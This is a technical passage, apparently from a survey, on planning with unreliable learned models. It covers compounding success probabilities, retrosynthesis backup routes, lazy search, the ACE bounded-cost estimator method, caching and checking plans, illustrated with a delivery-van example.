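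Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that the whole plan works, if each number is the probability that a step works *given that all the earlier steps worked*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a planner for a robot arm based on this principle. For each skill, such as picking up a hook or pulling a block closer, a network estimates the probability of success from the current state and the intended movement. Another model predicts the state that follows. The planner multiplies the probabilities along the predicted states and looks for the movements with the highest product. Adding the probabilities would not work, because ten skills at 0.9 each have the same sum as nine certain skills and one impossible one, even though the first plan has a 0.35 probability of success and the second has none.

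On two simple tasks, choosing movements by this product succeeded almost as often as a planner that tried out its candidates in an exact simulator, and took about a ten-thousandth of the time. The predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones.

The estimates were less reliable in unfamiliar states. Agia combined the method with a PDDL planner and placed some objects in positions not covered in the skills' training, such as behind the robot's base. On a packing task, discarding the plans with the most uncertain estimates raised the success rate substantially. On a task where planning with the plain product already succeeded 97% of the time, discarding such plans lowered the rate slightly.

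### Errors that do no harm

A wrong prediction spoils a plan only if the plan relies on it. For example, failing to predict that a crossing makes the van muddy matters only if a later action or the goal requires a clean van.

If the actions have written preconditions and effects, the builder can find the facts that matter by working backwards through the plan. The list starts with the facts in the goal. For each action, from the last to the first, the builder removes the facts that the action makes true and adds its preconditions. At each point, the list contains the facts that the rest of the plan needs, and errors about other facts are harmless. These harmless errors include ones that a later action corrects, such as an error about whether the van is muddy when the driver will wash it before it has to be clean.

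If only a quarter of the errors concern facts on the list, the effective reliability of each step rises from 98% to 99.5%, and the reliability of the thirty-step plan rises from 55% to 86%. An opaque predictor has no written preconditions to work back from, so the builder has to assume that any error might matter.

Steps also differ in reliability, and improving the weakest one usually helps most. If 29 steps each work 99.9% of the time and one works 80% of the time, the plan works 78% of the time. Making the 29 good steps perfect would raise this to 80%, but improving the weak step to 95% would raise it to 92%.

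A* can find the most reliable plan if each action has the cost −ln p, where p is its probability of working, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. This assumes that actions succeed or fail independently. A* also returns only one plan, and the user needs a good backup when even the best plan may well fail.

### Planning with reactions that may not work

Chemists have studied backup plans in the most detail, because their plans often fail. Retrosynthesis is the search for a chain of reactions that makes a given molecule. It starts from the target and looks for a reaction that would produce it, then for reactions that would produce that reaction's ingredients, and so on until every remaining ingredient is for sale. In planning terms, a reaction is an action whose preconditions are its ingredients and whose effect is its product. Routes branch because a reaction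 needs all its ingredients, and each must be bought or made.

Learned models propose reactions because nobody can list every possible reaction or simulate reactions efficiently. Tripp, Maziarz and colleagues (2024), in *Retro-fallback*, point out that earlier search methods mostly ignored the resulting uncertainty. They asked a trained chemist to review one standard model's proposals, and the chemist considered about 25% of them "obviously wrong". Other proposals look plausible but fail in the laboratory. Buying ingredients is also uncertain, since one popular supplier says it can make only 80% of the molecules in its virtual catalogue.

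Tripp and colleagues simplify this by assuming that each reaction either works or doesn't, and that each molecule either can be bought or can't. Their program randomly draws several hundred possible worlds from a probability model, each of which specifies the outcome of every reaction and every order. The model can make similar reactions succeed or fail together in most worlds, which a list of separate probabilities can't express.

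In each world, the program applies two rules, starting from the ingredients:

- A molecule is available if the chemist can buy it or if at least one reaction that makes it succeeds.
- A reaction succeeds if it works in this world and all its ingredients are available.

The share of worlds in which the target is available estimates the successful synthesis probability (SSP), the chance that at least one of the routes found so far works. Tripp and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute this probability exactly in time that grows only polynomially with the number of molecules and reactions in the search. Sampling is an adequate substitute, with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points for the 256 worlds they used during the search and 0.5 points for the 10,000 they used to score the results.

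### Choosing backups that fail separately

Suppose the search has found a route with two reactions. One makes an ingredient and works with 90% probability, and the other turns that ingredient into the target and works with 60% probability. If the two are independent, the route works with probability 54%. The search can now add one of two backups:

- Another way to make the ingredient, which also works with 90% probability. This route is as reliable as the original, but it uses the same final reaction. The chance that at least one route works rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or 59%.
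- A completely different route that works with 50% probability. The chance that at least one route works rises to 1 − 0.46 × 0.5, or 77%.

The separate route is a much better backup, even though it is less reliable by itself. If the two ways of making the ingredient are so similar that they always fail together, the backup that shares the final reaction adds nothing, and the chance of success stays at 54%. But if the final reaction worked 99% of the time, the backup that shares it would be the better choice, raising the chance of success to 98%, compared with 95% for the separate route. A search that scores one route at a time can't account for how a backup changes the plan's overall reliability.

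The retro-fallback algorithm gets the comparison right by focusing on the worlds in which every known route fails. For each unexplored molecule, it estimates the chance in each of these worlds that exploring the molecule would lead to a working route. It averages these estimates over all worlds, counting those where a known route already works as zero. It then explores the molecule with the highest average and recalculates. A backup that shares the main route's weak step therefore scores poorly.

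### What the retro-fallback experiments found

Tripp and colleagues tested the algorithm on 190 molecules that are hard to make. They had no trustworthy model of which reactions work, so they built four simple ones. In two of them, every reaction had a 50% chance of working. In the other two, the chance fell from about 75% for the highest-ranked proposal to about 10% for low-ranked ones. Outcomes were independent in one model of each pair, while in the other, similar reactions tended to succeed or fail together.

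Retro-fallback reached a higher SSP than three other search methods under all four models, and its lead was largest when outcomes were independent. Tripp and colleagues suspect this is because the reaction model outputs many nearly identical reactions, which are useful as backups only if they can fail separately. The most reliable single route was about equally good for all methods, so the gain came from backup routes. Most of the gain came from a small number of molecules.

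The lead was modest on a larger set of 5,838 molecules, where Tripp and colleagues used the model with falling probabilities and independent outcomes. In the table, Retro\* searches for the single lowest-cost route, Monte Carlo tree search balances promising routes against untried ones, and breadth-first search explores molecules in the order it finds them. The ranges cover two ways of guiding each search.

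| Search method | Average SSP | Molecules with at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| Retro-fallback | 67.6–68.7% | 72.0–73.2% |
| Retro\* | 65.4–65.9% | 68.6–69.1% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 65.0–65.4% | 68.4–68.6% |
| Breadth-first search | 61.7% | 65.3% |

These molecules have known routes, so the results can be checked without relying on the assumed probabilities. The most reliable route found used the same starting molecules as the known one in about 11% of cases, and the methods did not differ significantly.

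The probability model that guided each search also scored the result, and no chemist tried the routes. The experiments therefore show that retro-fallback is good at raising the SSP, but not that more of its routes would work in a laboratory. Tripp and colleagues warn that the SSP is not meaningful without a good model of which reactions work. They set the chance that a reaction works at 50% because it was a convenient number within the range they considered sensible, 20% to 60%. Across that range, the chance that a route of five independent reactions works varies from 0.03% to 8%.

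The SSP also counts every route the search has found, but Tripp and colleagues expect chemists to give up after trying about ten. If a hundred independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the SSP is 95%, but the chance that at least one of the first ten works is only 26%.

### Replacing samples with formulas

Retro-fallback is slow because it repeats its calculations for every sampled world. Tian, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Retro-prob*, calculate with the probabilities directly. A molecule that is for sale has probability 1. For any other molecule m, made by reactions r₁, r₂ and so on, and for a reaction r with ingredients m₁, m₂ and so on, the formulas are

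s(m) = 1 − (1 − s(r₁))(1 − s(r₂))…

s(r) = P(r) · s(m₁) · s(m₂)…,

where P(r) is the probability that the reaction works when its ingredients are available. The program can then calculate in one pass how much a small increase in each unexplored molecule's probability would raise the target's. It explores the molecule with the largest effect.

The formulas multiply probabilities as if the events were independent, so they overestimate how much a backup helps when both options depend on the same ingredient. Suppose two reactions can each make the target and always work, but both need an ingredient that only a third reaction produces, with 60% probability. The target is then available 60% of the time, but the formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Sampling avoids this mistake because it draws the third reaction's outcome once per world and uses it for both routes.

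The table shows the results for 50 molecules, with the SSP estimated by sampling. Retro\* appears twice, once with costs based on the same reaction probabilities as the other methods and once with its original costs.

| Method | Average SSP | Average SSP where a route was found | Molecules with a route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro-prob | 51% | 72% | 70% | 98 s |
| Retro-fallback | 20% | 48% | 42% | 233 s |
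| Retro\*, probability costs | 10% | 47% | 22% | 123 s |
| Retro\*, original costs | 22% | 25% | 86% | 33 s |

Retro-prob was more than twice as fast as retro-fallback and reached a much higher SSP. Retro\* with its original costs found routes for the most molecules, but those routes were the least likely to work, so the methods would have ranked quite differently by number of molecules solved.

The comparison is small, and its probabilities are assumptions too. A second model predicts the chemical bonds in each reaction's product, and an exponential formula converts the mismatch between the predicted and intended products into a probability. Tian, Zhang and Liu acknowledge that this formula still needs testing.

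Another of their results shows how misleading the product formulas can be. Retro-prob averaged 93% when scored by the formulas instead of by sampling, although it had found a complete route for only 62% of the molecules. Even if every molecule with a complete route scored 100%, the others must have averaged more than 80%. The likely reason is that the scoring gave every unexplored molecule a 0.1% chance of being available. A search can leave thousands of molecules unexplored, and if 3,000 of them each have an independent 0.1% chance of being available, there is a 95% chance that at least one is.

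### How well models now judge reactions

Making a synthesis route reliable is now harder than finding one on paper. The planner in *Retrosynthesis Planning via Worst-path Policy Optimisation in Tree-structured MDPs* (2025) finds a route for all 190 of the hard molecules. It sensibly learns to improve the worst branch of a route, because one failed branch ruins the whole synthesis. But a route's reliability depends on all its branches. If two independent branches each work 70% of the time, a route that needs both works only 49% of the time.

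Methods for judging single reactions have also improved. *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects proposals from several models and checks them for competing reactive sites, implausible mechanisms and a lack of similar reactions in the literature. On 350 molecules from industry, 4.6% of the system's top suggestions had serious chemical flaws, compared with four to six times that rate for leading general-purpose language models.

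This difference grows quickly over a route. If flaws are independent, a six-reaction route has no flaws 75% of the time when the flaw rate is 4.6%, but only 21% of the time when the rate is five times that. The chance of success in the laboratory is probably lower in both cases, because a reaction can pass every check and still fail.

Chemists and dispatchers can test such figures in the same way. They group the plans the planner chose by predicted probability of success, then count how many worked. If 100 plans with predictions between 80% and 90% succeeded only 60 times, the predictions are too high, since chance alone accounts for only about 5 percentage points either way. The cause may be overrated steps, errors that share a source, or the search's tendency to select overrated plans. The count reflects all of these together, so the builder can correct the predicted probabilities before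 finding out which cause is responsible.

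## Limiting the time spent running models during search

Every bound and probability in a plan comes from running a model, which can take much longer than the search itself. Evaluating a million ground actions beforehand, at 100 milliseconds per query, would take about 28 hours. A planner can skip most of these queries, but one of those it skips might have shown that its plan was bad.

### Evaluating everything first or on demand

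Weiss and Kaminka point out that a planner that evaluates every action before searching also has to run the best estimator on all of them, because it isn't yet known which actions will matter. If the planner evaluates actions only when the search reaches them, a quick estimator may be enough for some, and a search that reaches 2% of a million actions needs at most 33 minutes of queries.

The time spent deciding what to evaluate can cancel this saving. *CAPE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prepares an AI agent to upload data to a tool whose settings the agent can't see. The tool may expect commas or semicolons, and dates with the day or the month first. Each test run tries one file format under one combination of settings. The planner uses the results to choose which format the agent should try first and what it should try after each error. An early version recomputed the best plan after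 every test run. On one task it spent about 22 seconds replanning after some 600 runs. For one file type, its plans worked under 93.6% of the settings, compared with 98.4% for a planner that ran all the tests first.

CAPE always keeps a working plan, runs only the tests that could improve it, and updates only the affected parts. It took 22% less time than running all the tests first, and found the best plan in 502 of 504 cases. Nearly all of the saving came from one of the two file types, where the time fell from 18 seconds to 12, while for the other it fell from about 11.3 seconds to 11.0.

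### Lazy search

Lazy search runs the slow model only on plans that still look best. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, describe the general procedure:

1. Give every action a cost that is quick to compute and never too high.
2. Find the plan with the lowest total cost.
3. If the slow model has already run on every action in this plan, return the plan.
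4. Otherwise, run the slow model on one or more of the plan's unchecked actions, replace their costs with the results, and go back to step 2.

The table adds a fifth road to the van's map, a track from the riverbank to the interchange. The quick bounds come from each road's length and the highest and lowest speeds a van could plausibly average.

| Road | Quick bounds (minutes) | Slow model's bounds | True time |
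|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to interchange | 15–30 | 19–22 | 20 |
| Interchange to customer | 20–35 | 24–28 | 25 |
| Depot to riverbank | 12–24 | 14–16 | 15 |
| Riverbank to customer (ford) | 18–54 | 30–40 | 35 |
| Riverbank to interchange (track) | 10–40 | 14–18 | 16 |

Suppose for now that the slow model returns the true time. The quick lower bounds add up to 12 + 18 = 30 minutes for the ford route and 15 + 20 = 35 for the highway, so the planner checks the ford route first. If it checks each candidate from its start, the slow model returns 15 minutes for the drive to the riverbank and 35 for the crossing, for a total of 50. The highway is now the best candidate, and two more calls to the slow model return 20 and 25 minutes, for a total of 45. No other route can be faster, so the planner returns the highway after four calls, without running the slow model on the track.

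Checking from the end takes only three calls. The planner first checks the crossing, which takes 35 minutes, so the ford route takes at least 12 + 35 = 47 minutes. It then checks the two highway drives, which total 45 minutes, so it doesn't need the exact time to the riverbank.

The returned plan is as good as the one the planner would find by running the slow model on every action. All its costs come from the slow model, and every other plan has an estimated total at least as high, even if some of the quick estimates in that total are too low. This argument requires that the quick estimate never exceed the slow one. If the quick estimate can be up to ε times the slow one, the returned plan costs at most ε times as much as the best plan.

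Dellin and Srinivasa tested lazy search on a robot arm that had to reach for a mug, move it over a bin and return. Checking movements for collisions was the slow step. An ordinary A\* search, which evaluates every movement leaving each state it expands, checked 949 movements on average and took 270 seconds. Five versions of lazy search checked between 48 and 75 movements and took 6 to 8 seconds. Each map contained about 25,000 movements, so checking them all in advance would have taken about two hours at the same speed.

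A sixth version chose each check by drawing a thousand random guesses about which movements were blocked. It checked only 57 movements but took 3,400 seconds, nearly all of it spent choosing. Lazy search also has to search again after a check changes a cost. Mandalika, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning* that this becomes prohibitively slow on large or cluttered maps. Their method switches between searching and checking so that the total time stays low, and it can use past experience of which movements are often blocked.

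Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning*, asked whether any strategy could need fewer checks than lazy search when each road is either open or blocked. Any correct method has to check every road on the route it returns and find a blocked road on every shorter route. A lazy search that picked the right roads would need no more checks than any other method, but picking them requires knowing the answers in advance. When roads are blocked at random, it is sometimes better to check a road outside the current candidate route first, because the result shows which part of the map to rule out next. In the worst case, though, no correct method beats a well-designed lazy search by more than a constant factor.

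### Choosing between quick and slow estimators with ACE

Lazy search needs exact costs, but a learned model gives bounds at best. Lazy search also has to run the slow model on every action in the plan it returns, even where a quick estimate would do. The ACE algorithm of Weiss and Kaminka removes both requirements. Each action has a list of estimators, ordered from quickest to slowest, and each estimator returns a lower and an upper bound on the action's cost. The user sets a target B, such as 1.5, and the plan may cost at most B times as much as the best one.

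ACE works like A\* but keeps two totals for each state. The lower bounds along the path add up to g_min and the upper bounds to g_max. ACE orders states by f = g_min + h, and calculates the heuristic h from the quickest estimators' lower bounds. For each action it considers, it applies the estimators one after another until

- g_max / g_min for the path including this action is at most B,
- g_min is no lower than that of a path already found to the same state, or
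- no estimators are left.

For the van, let B be 1.5, and let h be 20 minutes at the interchange and 18 at the riverbank, as before.

1. The quick bounds for both roads out of the depot have a ratio of 2, so ACE runs the slow model on each. The interchange gets 19 to 22 minutes and f = 39. The riverbank gets 14 to 16 minutes and f = 32.
2. ACE takes the riverbank. With the quick bounds for the crossing, the ford route takes 32 to 70 minutes, a ratio of 2.19, so ACE runs the slow model. The route now takes 44 to 56 minutes, a ratio of 1.27, and the customer enters the queue with f = 44.
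3. By the track, the van would reach the interchange after at least 14 + 10 = 24 minutes. ACE already has a path there with a lower bound of 19, so it stops after the quick estimate.
4. ACE takes the interchange. With the quick bounds for the second highway drive, the route takes 39 to 57 minutes, a ratio of 1.46. This meets the target, so ACE doesn't run the slow model. Since 39 is below 44, the highway replaces the ford route.
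5. ACE takes the customer and returns the highway.

ACE ran the slow model on three of the five roads, whereas a planner that always used the best estimator would have run it on all five. Because the estimate for the first highway drive was accurate, ACE could meet its target with a loose estimate for the second. With a target of 1.4, ACE would have run the model on the second drive too, which would have narrowed the bounds to 43 and 50 minutes and lowered the ratio to 1.16.

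ACE always finds a plan if one exists. The ratio it reports is correct if all bounds hold and the heuristic h is consistent, meaning that no action reduces h by more than the lower bound on that action's cost. The returned plan then has the smallest lower bound of any plan, so its cost uncertainty ratio limits how much more it can cost than the best plan. ACE is certain to meet the target only if every action has an estimator whose upper bound is at most B times its lower bound.

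The proofs also assume that a slower estimator's bounds lie within those of a quicker one. A learned model's bounds may not, but the planner can check this without running any more models. If a road's length and a van's top speed imply that the drive takes at least 18 minutes, and the model's upper bound is 15, the model is wrong about that road.

### Why ACE can miss a target that is within reach

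When some actions have no tight estimator, ACE may stop refining an early action too soon. Suppose the target ratio of upper to lower bound is 1.5, and the quick estimator gives 10 to 15 minutes for the first drive. That range just meets the target, so ACE doesn't run the slow model, which would give 12 to 13. The only estimator for the second drive gives 10 to 16. The estimate for the whole route is then 20 to 31 minutes, a ratio of 1.55, which misses the target.

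Weiss and Kaminka therefore added a step after the search that runs the unused estimators on the actions of the returned plan. In this example, the step lowers the upper bound to 13 + 16 = 29 minutes, and the ratio 29/20 = 1.45 meets the target. The step leaves the lower bound at 20, although the slow model would raise this plan's to 22, because another plan might have a lower bound of 20 and dividing by 22 could then produce a false guarantee.

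ACE can also return a plan that misses the target when another plan meets it. Suppose one route takes 40 to 70 minutes, another takes 42 to 50, and no estimator can narrow either range. ACE returns the first route because it has the smallest lower bound, and reports a ratio of 70/40 = 1.75. But the second route takes at most 50 minutes and no route takes less than 40, so the second is at most 50/40 = 1.25 times as long as the best route. With a target of 1.3, ACE fails even though the second route meets the target. The extra step can't help, because it applies only to the returned plan.

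### Experiments with ACE

Weiss and Kaminka tested ACE on 20 competition problems. Each uncertain action had three synthetic estimators, whose upper bounds were 4, 2 and 1 times their lower bounds, so the third gave the exact cost. When every action was uncertain and the target was 1, which requires an optimal plan, ACE made 62% of the possible calls to the two more accurate estimators. It skipped the rest by dropping paths whose lower bounds had already ruled them out. It skipped more calls when the target was looser. ACE expanded about as many states as a search that used every estimator, so skipping calls did not make the search itself longer.

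In another 4,800 runs, the more accurate estimators were often missing.

| Target | ACE met the target | ACE with the extra step met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 34% |
| 2 | 57% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% |
| 3.5 | 93% | 96% |

The extra step took almost no time. At a target of 1.5, it ran in 174 cases and succeeded in 50, adding 511 time-consuming calls to the 133 million that the searches had made. The low success rate at this target is partly due to the test problems, some of which may not have had any plan that could meet it. In 510 of the 684 failures, ACE had already used every estimator on the returned plan. The results don't show how often a different plan would have succeeded.

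A more realistic test was a delivery problem in Ontario with 9 cities, 30 roads, 2 trucks and 6 packages. A drive cost $0.56 per kilometre plus $0.50 per minute. The quick estimator assumed a speed between 20 and 100 km/h, and the slow one used optimistic and pessimistic travel times from Google Maps. ACE made 2.5 million calls to the slow estimator, compared with 6.4 million for a planner that always used it. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per call, planning would take 7 hours instead of 18.

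These hours were calculated rather than measured, because Weiss and Kaminka had copied the travel times into a file beforehand. They are for the strictest targets, 1 and 1.1, which ACE could not meet; the best ratio it reached was 1.18. At a target of 2 the time falls to 2 hours, and at 2.4 ACE needed only seven slow calls. The quick estimator alone puts the cost of a drive between $0.86 and $2.06 per kilometre, already a ratio of about 2.4.

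The saving also depends on how often queries repeat. Weiss and Kaminka allowed for costs that differ from state to state, so the planner queried each road's travel time repeatedly. But all the travel times were for a Friday at 10 a.m., so there were at most 60 different answers, counting both directions of each road. If the planner had stored them, its queries would have taken less than a second in total. Weiss and Kaminka note that storing answers should help considerably, but leave it to later work. ACE is probably most useful where few queries repeat, for example because travel times depend on the departure time and the load.

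### Finding the best guarantee available

A user may not know which target is realistic. Weiss, Felner and Kaminka (2023), in *Tightest Admissible Shortest Path*, instead look for the smallest ratio that can be proved with the estimators. This ratio is U\* / L\*, where U\* is the smallest upper bound of any plan and L\* the smallest lower bound, both calculated with the best estimators. For the routes of 40 to 70 and 42 to 50 minutes, the ratio is 50/40 = 1.25, and the method returns the 42-to-50-minute route, which ACE did not return.

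This takes two searches. The search for L\* orders paths by their lower bounds. Like ACE, it stops refining an action once another path to the same state has a lower bound at least as good. The search for U\* can't do the same with upper bounds, because a slower estimator might still reduce a quick estimate of 60 minutes to 45, which would beat another path's upper bound of 50. The algorithm therefore adds the next action's *lower* bound to the path's upper bound so far, and drops the path if this sum is too high. It also drops paths that can't beat the upper bound of the plan from the first search.

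On 891 competition problems with synthetic estimators, the search for U\* made 43% fewer calls to the slowest estimator than a search that always used it. Using the upper bound from the first search avoided 35% of the remaining calls on average, though this varied from almost none to 98%. The best provable ratio ranged from 1.03 to 2.47, so a fixed target of 1.5 would be too easy for some problems and impossible for others.

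The search for L\* can also run in rounds, as Weiss, Felner and Kaminka (2022) show in *A Generalization of the Shortest Path Problem*. The first round relies mostly on quick estimates. Later rounds refine the paths that still matter and reuse all earlier estimates. On 914 problems, a single full search avoided 39% of the slowest calls, two rounds avoided 54% and ten rounds 55%. But two rounds expanded 1.8 times as many states as the single search, and ten rounds 8.5 times as many. Going by these averages, two rounds save time only if running the slowest estimator on every action the search meets would take at least about six times as long as the search itself. Ten rounds are faster than two only if it would take over 700 times as long.

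### Storing answers

During search, a planner can cache each prediction so that it doesn't have to run the model again on the same input. *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* cached whole plans in the same way to speed up training.

Caching is safest when the inputs are identical. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) examines planners that use a visual world model to improve their action sequences over many rounds. These planners encode the past observations and the goal again in every round, although neither changes during the search. Encoding each of them once reduces the encoder calls from 60 to 2 in a 30-round search, without changing how the planner evaluates its plans.

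Travel times are harder to cache, because the cache needs a separate entry for each combination of conditions that affects them. A planner that stores the crossing time under the road's name alone will use a dry-season time during a flood. Including the river level, the hour and the load in each entry's label prevents this, but the planner will then find a matching entry less often.

Stored answers also go out of date. CAPE can keep its test results because it assumes that the tool's settings never change, that the same call always gets the same response and that a failed call changes nothing. Travel times on roads are less stable. In *Interleaved LLM and Motion Planning for Generalized Multi-Object Collection* (2025), a robot stores the measured cost of each action and, after each new measurement, replaces it with the average of the stored and new values. If a van planner did this and the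 crossing slowed permanently from 22 minutes to 35, the stored time would be 28.5 minutes after one slow trip and 31.75 after two. After the first slow trip, the ford route would still look faster than the 45-minute highway, so the planner would send a second van through the river.

A stored time that is too high can last much longer. If the crossing took 35 minutes during a flood and takes 22 afterwards, the planner keeps choosing the highway, so no trip over the crossing corrects the entry. Running the model again on the final plan takes only a few calls, but it can't bring back a route that an outdated entry has ruled out. Each entry therefore needs an expiry time based on how quickly conditions change on that road.

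### Running several queries at once

A planner can also save time by sending queries in batches. A neural network can often process a hundred inputs in little more time than one, and many online services answer several requests at once. In lazy search, the planner can send all the unchecked actions of a candidate plan together. For the van, this takes four calls in two batches, while checking from the end of the plan takes three calls one after another. Batching can therefore add calls, which matters if the service charges for each one.

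*MPLP* (2021) keeps searching with optimistic costs while many parallel threads run the slow model on the relevant actions. This requires an action's next state to be available before its cost, as it is with hand-written effects. If the search has to run an opaque predictor to get the next state, *ePA\*SE* (2022) is more suitable. It runs the model on several actions in parallel and still guarantees an optimal plan. With both methods, adding threads stops helping beyond a certain number.

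### Using cheap stand-ins

A quick learned model can replace a slow one for part of the search. In lazy search, if the quick model underestimates a cost, the planner runs the slow model on a road it could have ignored. If the quick model overestimates a cost, the planner can miss a good plan. Suppose it predicts 36 minutes for the second highway drive, which actually takes 25. The highway route then appears to take at least 15 + 36 = 51 minutes, so the planner returns the 50-minute ford route without running the slow model on the highway.

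ACE also relies on the quick model's upper bounds. In the van example, nothing checked the upper bound of 35 minutes for the second highway drive. If that bound came from an untested quick model and the drive took 50 minutes, the trip would take 70 minutes, far above the guaranteed limit of 57. The builder should run both models on a sample of actions before relying on the quick one. The sample should include actions that the planner rejects, because an overestimated cost can make it reject a good action.

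Sometimes the slow model is a language model. Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, call it only when two cheaper sources fail:

- If an action has written preconditions and effects, the planner uses them with a confidence of 1.
- If it has none but appears in execution logs, the planner predicts its most frequent effect. The confidence is the number of recorded executions divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1.
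- For any other action, a language model predicts the effect with a fixed confidence of 0.5, and the planner stores the answer for that state and action.

The planner assigns a lower value to states it reaches through low-confidence predictions. It also merges paths that lead to the same state, so they share stored results.

GATS solved all 100 synthetic test tasks without calling a language model during planning, though setting up its action model took about 50 calls beforehand. LATS, a search method that calls a language model throughout, solved 92% with 37 calls per task. But Williams and Nowicki gave GATS written rules for every action, while LATS had to infer what each action does. They acknowledge that this favoured GATS. Removing GATS's language-model layer made no difference to the results, so the experiment doesn't test how well that layer's predictions work in a plan. Williams and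 Nowicki project that the layer would handle about 10% of predictions in domains without complete rules.

The confidence values could also mislead a planner. If six of ten recorded vans crossed the ford and four got stuck, the formula gives a confidence of 1 because there are ten records, so the planner treats the crossing as certain. A better estimate would be 0.6, the share of recorded executions that had the predicted effect.

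Language models can also propose the plans. In one method from *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (2024), a language model writes a complete plan, a world model checks it, and the language model revises it after each round of feedback. This is lazy search with a language model in place of the shortest-path algorithm.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows how running fewer simulations can leave actions unchecked. Its agents pay for each tool they use, and the system simulates a proposed action before approving it. If the next action resembles the one in the simulated plan and is within budget, the system approves it without a new simulation, even if some of its arguments differ. A van planner that did this might approve a crossing with 800 kg on board after simulating one with 200 kg. The system also bars a tool for the rest of the task if it once predicts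 that the tool will probably fail, so one pessimistic prediction can rule out every plan that needs the tool.

### Stopping at a time limit

Most planners must return a plan within a fixed time. Stopping a lazy search early is risky, since the current candidate may look best only because its unchecked costs are underestimated. If the van's planner checks actions from the start of the route and runs out of time after one model call, its candidate is the ford route at 15 + 18 = 33 minutes. Checking the crossing, the one remaining action, would raise the total to 50 minutes.

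*How Much Planning Is Enough?* found that the search effort needed for good results varied substantially between combinations of model and task. A single time limit would therefore cut some searches short or waste time on others. For each kind of task, a builder can raise the limit on test problems until the true cost of the chosen plans stops falling.

The planner also needs a safe plan to return when time runs out. CAPE starts with a tested plan and replaces it only with tested plans that work under every setting the first one handled. The van's planner could similarly check the usual highway route first, which takes two calls, and return it unless it finds and checks a better route in time. If it has no fully checked plan, it should mark the unchecked actions in the plan it returns, so that the dispatcher can check the crossing before the van leaves.

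## Checking a plan before and during execution

A planner returns a plan because its model predicts that every action is possible and that the final state satisfies the goal. Checking the plan against the same model repeats those predictions, so it can expose a bug in the search but not an error in the model. *SCOPE* (2026) first checks plans with a PDDL validator, which compares each action with the symbolic model, and then runs them in a simulator. Some plans pass the validator but fail in the simulator, which can happen when a plan tries to open a container that is already open.

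### Independent checks

A real test needs information that the planner's model did not use. Hand-written constraints are the weakest source because they catch only mistakes that someone foresaw, but they are quick to run, so every plan should go through them. Some constraints should cover the plan as a whole. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) runs a robot arm's path through a separately built model of the workspace and rejects it if it enters an unsafe cell. The arm's controller can't detect this problem because each reach works by itself and the collision comes from combining them. Similarly, every drive in the van's plan may be legal while the total exceeds the driver's permitted hours.

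A second learned model can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, but only where its errors differ from the first model's. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same house-price data and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlations were often above 0.7 for models of similar types. They were still moderate to strong among eight models that were identical except that each had a different input variable removed.

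Suppose that each of two models wrongly approves the ford on a share p of days, and that the correlation between these mistakes is ρ. Both are wrong on a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of days. If p is 10%, this is 1% for independent models and 7.3% for a correlation of 0.7. The second model then catches only 27% of the first one's mistakes instead of 90%. It should therefore use a different method and preferably different data, such as river-gauge records instead of van trips.

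A detailed simulator doesn't depend on the trip log, but it may leave out a process that matters to the plan. Physics engines calculate motion and contact but omit things like curing glue and wind. In *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes the missing processes into the simulator and estimates unknown quantities from a robot's experiments. The agent then simulates each candidate plan with many plausible values of those quantities and picks the plan that succeeds most often. In a test on a real robot, the simulator predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and it slid 9.9 cm. A van planner could likewise simulate the ford at every plausible river level instead of only the most likely one.

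A trial run is the strongest check because it can reveal effects that the model omits, but one trial tests only that day's conditions. A crossing that fails one time in ten passes a single trial 90% of the time. The trial can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so the first van across should be empty and have a tow rope attached.

### Trying plans until one passes

When a plan fails a check, the planner can propose another. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot arm that rearranges two to four blocks. The system extracts symbolic rules from one neural network. Each rule has several possible effects and their observed frequencies. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the exact positions of the blocks after each action.

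The planner works as follows:

1. It creates 100 versions of the symbolic model, drawing one effect for each rule at random according to the frequencies.
2. A classical planner looks for a plan in each version.
3. Starting with the plan that came up most often, the dynamics model predicts where the blocks will end up. The planner accepts the first plan whose predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal.
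4. If no plan passes, an A*-style search looks for one using the dynamics model alone.

A plan succeeded if every block ended up within 5 cm of its goal position. Of the symbolic plans that passed the check, 94.2% succeeded, and of those rejected, 90.9% would have failed. About 60% of problems needed no further search. On these, the symbolic planner took 0.006 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds for a search with the dynamics model. The combined planner succeeded about as often as that search, and with four blocks it took 4.8 seconds on average instead of 8.6.

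The 94.2% figure would not hold on harder problems, because it depends on how many of the proposed plans are good. Suppose a check passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If half the proposals are good, 95% of accepted plans work. If only one in ten is good, 68% do. If the planner proposes twenty bad plans and the check's mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the planner keeps proposing plans until the check wrongly accepts one. A builder should therefore record how many plans the planner tried, and trust a plan accepted on the twentieth attempt less than one accepted on the first.

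The fallback search has no independent check, because it uses the same dynamics model to find a plan and to check it. Errors also build up over several predictions. The combined planner solved only 60% of problems generated with five random actions.

The two networks also have the same training objective, the same 160,000 recorded actions as training data and, except for one function, the same architecture. Dogangun and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration rarely produced some of the transitions that long plans need. Neither network can learn a transition that is missing from the data, so the second may accept the first one's mistake. Similarly, if the trip log contains no crossing at high water, two models trained on it may both accept such a crossing.

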